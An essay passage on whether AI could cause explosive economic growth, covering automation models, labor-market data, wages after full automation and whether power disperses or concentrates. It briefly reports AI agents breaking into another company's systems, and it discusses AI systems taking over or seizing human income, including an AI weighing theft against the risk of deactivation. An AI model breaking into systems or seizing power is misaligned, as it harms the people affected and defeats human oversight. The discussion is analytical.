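Forecasts for comparable events differ by decades. In early 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. The other dates that Ord collected fall between these. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2050. Patel's median was 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ord's median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo, Patel and Ord do not require AI to do every remote task, so part of the gap between their dates and Erdil's comes from his stricter standard. The forecasts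 also overlap far more than a comparison of medians would show, because Erdil gives a 30 percent chance of full automation by 2035, which is later than both Kokotajlo's and Patel's median dates.

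## How growth could become explosive without a research feedback loop

On the broad-automation view, the economy would grow ten times faster once AI can do most work, mainly because companies could then build more labor. An economy can now invest part of its output in more machines, but it cannot quickly add people to run them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. AI that does people's work would remove this limit, because investors could add workers and machines together.

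Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. If all inputs are accumulable and doubling them doubles output, the growth rate is:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Today a dollar of capital yields about a third of a dollar of output a year. An economy that saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year would grow by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. If a dollar of capital yielded a dollar of output, growth would be 20 percent. More saving alone isn't enough for explosive growth, since an economy with today's ratio of output to capital would grow by only 28 percent a year even if it saved all its output.

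How far the ratio rises depends on what an AI worker costs. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a simple model to the American economy of 2019 and counted AI workers as part of the capital stock. From the price of chips and an estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker as productive as a person at about $15,000. Their formula gives these results at 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation:

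| Cost of an AI worker | Output per dollar of capital | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| $30,000 | 0.93 | 18% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 76% |

The top row uses a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power, which makes AI workers too expensive to speed up growth. The $30,000 row uses the review's price for one H100, which Erdil has since treated as roughly equal to one brain. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as projected in the review, the cost of an AI worker would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

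These costs don't include robots. The review mentions industrial welding robots at about $100,000 each. Adding that to the $15,000 for every AI worker would bring growth back down to about 4 percent. Growth could be higher than that, because office work needs no robots, a robot can work more hours than a person, and mass production would lower its price. Even so, by this calculation explosive growth depends about as much on cheap robots as on cheap chips.

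### Why growth might keep speeding up

So far growth is fast but steady. It accelerates only if productivity rises as the economy grows. If the number of machines and AI workers doubles, output doubles, and research spending can double too. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, which brings output to 2.5 times its original level. The economy can then invest 2.5 times as much in the next round.

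An economy has increasing returns to scale when doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. In the review's model, growth keeps accelerating if d + r is greater than 1, where d measures how output responds to all the inputs that can be accumulated and r measures the returns to research. With r at 0.32, d has to exceed 0.68, so doubling those inputs would need to raise output by more than about 60 percent. Without any returns to research, it would need to raise output by more than 100 percent.

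Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar happened through most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The link broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and AI workers would restore it.

This part of the argument depends on research, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' later claim that research plays a minor role. The 0.32 figure also assumes that all growth in total factor productivity comes from research, which Erdil and Barnett later called unsupported. Epoch AI's essay on broad automation relies instead on other sources of productivity, such as learning by doing, in which companies get better at making something as they make more of it. It doesn't estimate how strongly these sources respond to a larger economy. If they respond weakly, AI could still bring the fast, steady growth in the table, but ever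 faster growth would need a great deal of automated research.

### Reinvestment across the supply chain

This loop depends on owners reinvesting in robots and in everything that chips require, including factories, mines, electricity and construction, so Erdil expects it to begin only after AI has automated much of the economy. A software loop, by contrast, could run inside one company on the chips it already has.

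Explosive growth would require the world's stock of physical capital to grow by about 30 percent a year. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by 15 percent in its best year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that twice China's best rate is not far-fetched when AI workers help with the building. But China was largely copying factories that already existed elsewhere, and an economy at the technological frontier would have to expand industries that nobody has run on that scale.

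### Nine objections and their odds

Assuming AI that can do nearly all work, Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. They used verbal labels for fixed probability ranges, where "unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
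| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | The gains are too large for all countries to forgo |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Current use is far below the limits |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The slowest plausible transition takes 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors show little consistent bias |
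| Research gets harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | This covers too little of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them replaced labor in general |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% | The limits are several orders of magnitude away |

Each of the nine objections looks unlikely to block explosive growth by itself, but together they could be a serious obstacle. If they were independent, with a 20 percent chance of success for each of the first five and 5 percent for each of the rest, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be only about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless put the chance of explosive growth at about even, because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of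 capable AI systems are good at getting around one obstacle, they are probably good at getting around others. Erdil and Besiroglu call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. The overall verdict depends on how closely the objections are linked, which nobody has measured.

Their reply on slow automation also relies on when the gains arrive. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones adds the most to output because it removes the remaining bottlenecks. Steady automation would therefore bring slow growth for years, then very fast growth at the end.

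### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's computer model of this process, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it, so GATE is a more exact version of their argument and not an independent check on it.

GATE has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and on hardware and software research into effective compute (chips and software combined). The second determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" the available chips can run on each. The third calculates output from these digital workers, human workers, machines and natural resources. An imaginary planner then divides the output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time, and the cycle repeats.

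The share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute, C, behind the largest training run. Below a starting level C₀, the share stays at its initial value f₀. At a level T, AI can do everything. In between, the rule is:

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

Suppose f₀ is 10 percent, C₀ is 10^28 operations and T is 10^34. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates another 15 percent of all tasks, and a training run of 10^30 operations would bring the automated share to 40 percent. A narrower gap between C₀ and T makes automation more sudden. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

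Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that at the default settings, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year at around 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

A rough calculation shows where the early growth comes from. Suppose AI does 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities and workers move to the other 70 percent. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, total labor input rises to about 2.5 times its original level. If labor has a weight of 0.6 and the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by about 70 percent. That is about 20 percent growth a year if the automation takes three years, but less than 4 percent if it takes 15. The early surge therefore depends on rapid automation, which depends on enormous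 investment.

The model's default run departs from reality. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 25 times actual spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026, and growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They tried three more cautious assumptions: investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, AI research pays off less for those who fund it, and workers cannot change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

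Potlogea and Ho treat the gap in investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they accept that investors may see an error in the model. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) says that in the model, AI without a body can replace people at every task, when many tasks would need robots. GATE also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate everything, and it leaves out shortages of training data.

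Other omissions lead the model to underestimate growth. AI in GATE cannot do research that improves technology in the rest of the economy, so growth comes from more labor and capital. This makes GATE a fair test of whether growth could become explosive without automated research in general, but it also means that growth levels off after full automation instead of speeding up forever. Epoch AI advises using the results to understand how the parts of the model interact, not as forecasts.

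### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists' main objection is the Baumol effect that Aghion and colleagues described, in which the tasks left to people limit growth. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited output on every other task leaves these ceilings:

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Ceiling if workers stay where they are | Ceiling if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
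| 5% | 20 times today's output | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |

The two columns differ because people who no longer drive trucks or keep accounts could switch to work that still needs people. In practice, many would need years of training and some could not switch, so the true ceiling lies between the two.

Output can grow explosively on its way to a ceiling, but whether it does depends as much on the speed of automation as on the height of the ceiling. At 30 percent a year, output would take about six years to rise fivefold and eleven to rise twentyfold. If the same gains took 40 years, growth would average only 4 percent a year for the fivefold rise and 8 percent for the twentyfold rise.

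In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks "weak links" and argues that the large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of them. He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than computers did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

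The formula behind the table gives the same pattern. Automating the first 5 percent of tasks raises output by about 5 percent if workers do not move to other tasks. Cutting the share of tasks that AI cannot do from 10 to 5 percent doubles the maximum output. Jones and the proponents of broad automation agree that most of the gains come late, but disagree about how long the early period of small gains lasts.

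Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. An economy gains from automation mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy (2026), a Princeton seminar series, automation accounts for around half of past growth. The numbers are preliminary, and an abstract that Marginal Revolution (2026) quoted in February gave a gap of at least 5 points, on a slightly different measure.

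Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites results in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The blogger Bayesian Investor reports in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

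The past is good evidence that weak links exist but weaker evidence about how long they will last. Earlier machines each took over a narrow set of tasks and left the rest to people. An AI that could learn any remaining task would remove the weak links. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates cannot show whether such an AI is 10 or 100 years away, and neither can the GATE model, because its users choose how much computing power full automation needs. The elasticity between tasks is also uncertain, and *GATE* acknowledges that there is very little evidence for setting it.

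### Energy, land, regulation and demand

Some inputs, such as land and energy, stay scarce no matter how many workers there are. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if each dollar of output needed as much land and energy as it does now. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 percent a year, so growth could exceed 30 percent in some years.

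These figures show how large the economy could get, but not how fast it could grow. At 30 percent growth and unchanged energy efficiency, energy supply would have to double about every two and a half years. Grids, permits and turbine factories would constrain growth long before the supply of sunlight did. The GATE model includes costs that rise with the speed of expansion, but *GATE* lists electricity and chip manufacturing among the constraints that the model does not fully capture.

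Growth could also accelerate even if land and natural resources were limited. In the review's model, accumulable inputs need a combined elasticity of only 0.68, so fixed inputs would stop the acceleration only if their elasticity exceeded 0.32. The elasticity of land and resources is probably lower than that today, but their importance would rise as they became scarce relative to everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, based on how rarely new bottlenecks have appeared in history. They lower this estimate substantially after looking at particular inputs.

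Erdil and Besiroglu compare regulating AI to regulating the machines of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which slowed the weapons' spread but didn't stop it. They grant that huge data centers are easy to find, but argue that better algorithms and cheaper chips would let people train powerful AI with less equipment.

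The comparison works best for bans on AI itself. Governments could also slow growth without a ban, by requiring a person to make decisions in courts, hospitals and planning offices, and each such rule would create a weak link. At an elasticity of 0.5, rules that kept people in tasks worth 20 percent of the economy would limit the gain to between 5 and 25 times. This would not require a treaty, because many countries already have such rules for their own reasons.

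A preference for human work could also create weak links. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play far better, and many may want a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu think people will prefer humans for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.7 and workers can move into the tasks that remain human, output could still grow at least a thousandfold. In their pessimistic case, with 25 percent of tasks and an elasticity of a third, output rises only eightfold. That rise would have to happen within about eight years for growth to average 30 percent a year.

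A less obvious problem is that more workers may not keep making people richer without new products. Doubling the population might double output, but it does not make each person twice as rich. Adding AI workers has to raise consumption per person, and people don't want ever more copies of the same goods, such as cars. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology. This is convincing for housing, health care and personal services, but less so for the later stages of a long boom.

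### Signs in economic data

The start of this process might look much like an ordinary investment boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper that uses companies' spending to work out how large a boom they expect. The five largest cloud companies invested roughly $380 billion in 2025, and the paper projects $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. This spending shows that companies expect large returns, but investors also expected large returns from the internet in the 1990s.

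Output per unit of capital is more informative. In an ordinary boom, the capital stock grows faster than output, so this ratio falls. In Erdil and Besiroglu's mechanism, the ratio has to rise well above a third, because AI workers make other capital more productive. It could fall at first, while companies build data centers ahead of demand, so only a lasting rise would be strong evidence of this mechanism.

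The pattern across industries should differ too. If chip production doubled every year while electricity, construction and robot production grew at their usual pace, those slower industries would be weak links limiting AI's effect on growth. Growth led by research would show up first as higher total factor productivity, whereas growth from added AI workers would show up mostly as more capital, if statisticians counted those workers correctly.

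The size of the growth rate is less informative in the early years. A few years of 4 or 5 percent growth would fit an ordinary technology boom, the slow early growth in Jones's account, or the first stage of an explosion. One forecast in Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) is that AI will raise productivity by 15 percent over about ten years, or 1.4 percent a year, without any robots. Anthropic has published economic scenarios to 2030 but attaches no probabilities to them.

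Comparing growth with the share of tasks AI has taken over would be a better test. Even with the more cautious settings, the economy in GATE grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. If AI reached that share and growth stayed below 5 percent for several years, either companies would be very slow to use it or the remaining tasks would matter much more than GATE assumes. A growth rate that kept rising as the economy got larger would be the strongest evidence for increasing returns, since catch-up growth like China's slows as a country approaches the frontier.

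## Jobs, wages and public reaction while automation spreads

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett expect the waves of automation before explosive growth to change public attitudes as well as labor markets. They conclude that nobody should plan on public opinion staying the same until AI becomes transformative.

Whether AI automates ordinary jobs or AI research first determines how much warning people get. If AI took over bookkeeping, then customer support, then most office administration, voters would see it happen, and governments could change taxes, benefits and the rules for AI before it reached its most powerful stage. If an AI laboratory automated its own research first, most people would still be in their usual jobs when systems far beyond human ability appeared. But a warning doesn't guarantee a good response, and voters might block automation in some occupations.

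### How far AI has spread

A US Census Bureau survey gives the broadest measure of AI adoption. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that 22 percent of American businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year. Based on businesses' expectations, that share would rise by about three more points over the next six months.

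These figures do not continue the older series, because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the old question, the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, was 11 percent in late 2025, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. On the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports 32 percent for November to January. Most of the increase probably comes from the change in wording.

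Much of this use is shallow. In a February survey, about half of the businesses using AI seemed to use it for none of the tasks the Census Bureau listed. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that 61 percent of service firms in and around New York used AI in August, up from 40 percent a year earlier. But at the median adopter, only 17 percent of workers used it. If all the service firms were the same size and every adopter matched that median, about one in ten of their workers would be using AI.

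Large companies have expanded their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27 percent in 2025. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had affected their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

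### From more code to more products

In software, individual gains can disappear before they reach profits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double output per engineer within a year, which he measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The company approached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent on first using AI, kept growing with practice, and doubled only after about nine months of use.

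The extra code needed review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, so quality had not visibly fallen. The gains were large in newer code and almost absent in old code. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because this company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

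Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

If the elasticity of substitution between coding and all the other work behind a release is 0.5, the formula for scarce inputs gives the other work a weight of about 64 percent when 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and releases may still catch up, but they fit Jones's account of weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the cost of having people check AI's work will limit growth more than the cost of automation.

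### Few layoffs, but fewer openings for the young

Few businesses report cutting staff because of AI. The table includes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended the bank's program for small-business owners (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Businesses | Use AI | Cut staff because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | All American businesses | 22% (July) | 2% of employers (February) |
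| New York Fed | Service firms in its region | 61% | 4% of AI users |
| New York Fed | Manufacturers in its region | 51% | None |
| Goldman Sachs | Owners from its program | 86% | 6% of AI users |

These percentages count businesses, not jobs, and one large employer can cut more jobs than thousands of small ones. They also leave out people a company never hired. Among the New York service firms using AI, 15 percent said they had hired fewer people because of it, though 13 percent said they had hired more.

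The clearest sign of harm is among young people. In an August 2026 update to their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This figure compares groups and does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", but a company that stops hiring beginners can shrink without laying anyone off. The New York Fed notes that AI can do many of the routine tasks companies give to new employees.

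Companies expect AI to affect staffing more than it has so far. In McKinsey's survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year, up from 32 percent in 2025. But the share who reported a decline over the past year was only about half the share who had predicted one. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms expect AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year.

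### Public reaction before mass displacement

Erdil and Barnett expected public opinion to shift because people would see AI taking jobs. Tran instead describes a "simmering fear" of mass job losses while AI has had little effect on employment. But about 3,000 American employees surveyed for the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Firm Data on AI* expected, on average, that AI would raise employment by 0.5 percent over three years, according to the Japanese news site @IT. Executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries expected it to lower employment by 0.7 percent.

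Politicians have responded at least as much to dangerous AI systems as to lost jobs. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. In October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with witnesses from the laboratories, according to KSAT. This was a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public attention can therefore come earlier than Erdil and Barnett expected, and for a different reason, as long as laboratories disclose such incidents.

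### Why disruption lags behind ability

AI's abilities have so far grown faster than its effects on the labor market. Erdil and Barnett expected companies to deploy AI widely as it learned more tasks. Yet even after models matched experts on GDPval, Epoch AI called the economic effects "muted". AI also appears to have accelerated research at Anthropic before displacing large numbers of workers. The prediction could still be right, since neither science as a whole nor economic growth has sped up dramatically, but mass layoffs might be a late warning sign.

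Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that powerful technologies spread slowly because organizations need years to change how they work and people are cautious about using new systems where mistakes are dangerous. In an August post, the New York Fed (2026) gives a similar example of steam power lasting a long time on American rivers before modern propulsion replaced it. The slow gains at the software company He and colleagues studied fit this account. However, among New York businesses that did not use AI, about half said it did not suit their kind of work, a quarter said it was not yet good enough, and a third lacked staff with the right skills. Both AI's missing abilities and slow organizations therefore seem to matter. Displacement should rise sharply once agents become reliable if missing abilities matter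 more, but even much better agents would change little for years if organizations are the main obstacle.

### What full automation could do to wages

As long as AI can do only part of the work, it can raise wages, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Erdil and Barnett expect a long period in which AI is better than people at some tasks but worse at complementary ones.

Once AI can do everything, companies can add workers as fast as they can build chips and robots. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, examines this case, using AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He starts from the standard result that in a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. With productivity A, labor L and capital K, the equations are:

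output = A × L^a × K^b

wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage unless capital or productivity also rises. Barnett then adds land, which investment cannot increase. The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| Labor | Capital | Productivity | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.40 |
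| 10 times | 10 times | Unchanged | 0.79 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | Unchanged | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 3 times | 1.50 |

A shortage of physical capital could lower wages soon after AGI arrives, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling infrastructure such as the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. But AI could speed up construction and research, and Barnett thinks technological progress might keep wages stable or rising for many years. He is more pessimistic about the distant future, because progress must eventually reach physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. He puts the chance that wages fall below the minimum a person needs to survive at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

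Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work where AI's lead over them is smallest. Barnett agrees that there would still be jobs, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that they would pay enough to buy food. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually reduce their number and raise wages again. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep working at wages too low for a person to live on.

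Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 growth model implies a less extreme fall in wages. In it, a person no more productive than an AI worker can earn no more than the yearly cost of using one. Once machines and AI workers produce nearly everything, each dollar of capital earns about as much per year as it produces. If an AI worker costs $15,000 to build and a dollar of capital yields $1.50 of output, using that worker costs about $22,500 a year. If building one costs $5,000, the yearly cost falls to about $16,000. Both yearly figures are far below average American pay, though better technology would raise them.

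### When wages would rise instead

In Restrepo's (2025) model in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and people end up earning at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Even so, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, which is a more hopeful result for workers as a group.

To prove this, he imagines that some workers move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they did before. If total wages outside the zone were lower than the old total, this move would raise the economy's output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages outside cannot be lower. The result applies only to the sum of all wages, so some workers could still lose badly.

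The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need machines or land, they have to compete for them with AI companies that can pay more. This is why wages can fall in Erdil and Besiroglu's model but not in Restrepo's. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise.

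In one model, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero even when wages rise. If AI had nine times the computing power needed to replace every worker, labor would receive at most a tenth of all income. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share. If that share fell from 60 to 6 percent, output would have to grow more than tenfold for total wages to rise.

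Wages are most likely to hold up if machines, land and energy do not become bottlenecks, or if technology improves fast enough to make up for any shortage of them. Barnett adds that laws protecting workers, customers' preference for human workers and distrust of AI in management could keep wages up.

In Restrepo's model, how visible the change is depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a task but computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and only the algorithm is missing, a breakthrough can affect a whole occupation at once. Wages in that occupation then drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its workers could do. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from more computing power, which fits the gradual path better. That path would give governments more time to respond, but it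 would also shock the public less.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, accept in *Life after work* (2025) that wages may collapse, but they expect most people to become much richer through investments, property and government payments. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose tenfold along with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year. Whether people received such sums would depend on who owned the capital and how governments taxed it. The money might also come too late for the first people to lose their jobs, who would need support before the economy had grown much richer.

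## Whether economy-wide automation spreads power or concentrates it

If most people can no longer live on wages, their influence will depend heavily on who controls the AI systems. In AI 2027, control passes either to the systems themselves or to a small committee. Proponents of the broad-automation view expect neither. Besiroglu told Patel that the change would come through "many, many organizations and companies", and that economic forces would shape it more than any laboratory's preferences would. In such a world, no actor gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all the others combined.

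### The case for dispersal

The authors never set out this argument in one place, but their writings and interviews suggest four premises:

1. AI progress needs chips, data, energy and customers, and no single actor owns them all.
2. AI's abilities grow step by step, so rivals stay close behind the leader.
3. AI systems work for many owners whose interests conflict.
4. An AI system or company that depends on trade and law gains more by keeping them than by seizing power.

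The first two are inferences. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett write that progress will be incremental and come mainly from more computing infrastructure, and that companies will deploy AI widely. They do not discuss power, but if progress depends on a growing industry, no laboratory can pull far ahead with clever software alone. In the interview with Patel, Erdil granted that one person's peculiar preferences could become more influential after a software-only singularity.

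When Patel asked whether AI systems that made up most of the economy would take over, Erdil doubted that "all AI" was a natural group, and asked why young people in an economy don't band together either. Besiroglu said that AI would do better by using existing markets and supply chains than by setting up on an island of its own.

In an April 2024 addition to the forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett (2020) wrote that probably no individual AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AIs with goals of their own to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their work for property. In a reply on his December 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he gave the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. Stealing could get it deactivated, and it would then make none, but if it can own property, it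 can earn money and buy them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the legal version of this idea. They argue that rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims would let people and AIs trade repeatedly on a small scale, and that the value of future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Erdil adds that people may have little left for AI systems to seize. If people received 1 percent of all income, taking it would raise the AIs' income by only about 1 percent, and it would damage the rules that help the AIs cooperate. The argument is weaker halfway through the transition. AI systems with half of all income could double their income by taking the rest, though they would also be less sure of winning.

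### How long anyone stays ahead

Recent competition between laboratories supports the second premise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

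Open models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Their October 2025 estimate was three months.

However, the lead has passed only between companies in the same country. Epoch AI reports that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A government that controlled the American laboratories would therefore have had a much steadier lead than any one company.

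The index also leaves out models that laboratories use internally, and it measures models' general ability, not who has access to them. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Rivals can have similar scores on the index even when very few people can use the strongest tools for a particular purpose.

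The first premise holds in that nobody owns everything AI needs, but few can afford to compete. Anthropic reportedly spent about $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Chips go through many production steps in different countries, and the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML. No country could easily make these chips alone, but the narrow supply chain also lets a few companies and governments decide who gets them. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips.

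A four-month lag would also matter more if progress were faster. If software efficiency triples every year, a leader four months ahead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress became ten times faster and the rival still needed four months to catch up, the leader's software would be about 39 times as efficient. Copying might speed up as well, but we can't tell from the record since 2024 whether it would keep pace. The second premise therefore depends on the claim that AI research cannot speed itself up much on a fixed stock of chips.

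### When growth widens a lead

A lead could widen even without a software loop. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It uses a simple model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant:

output at time t = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

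When k is 1, this equals 1 ÷ (1/Y₀ − t). The table compares two economies that start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio under equal, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

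The larger economy grows twice as fast as the smaller one at the start and six times as fast by time 0.4. If it starts out growing 20 percent a year, one unit of time is ten years, so its lead reaches 6 to 1 after four years.

This is a serious problem for the dispersal argument because it uses an assumption that Erdil and Barnett share. They expect a larger economy to have increasing returns to scale, so they think growth could keep accelerating. The same returns also widen a larger economy's lead over smaller ones. If AI brought fast but steady growth instead, an economy twice the size of another would stay twice the size. Someone who expects both accelerating growth and lasting dispersal therefore needs to explain why smaller economies would keep up.

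### Trade, leaks and war

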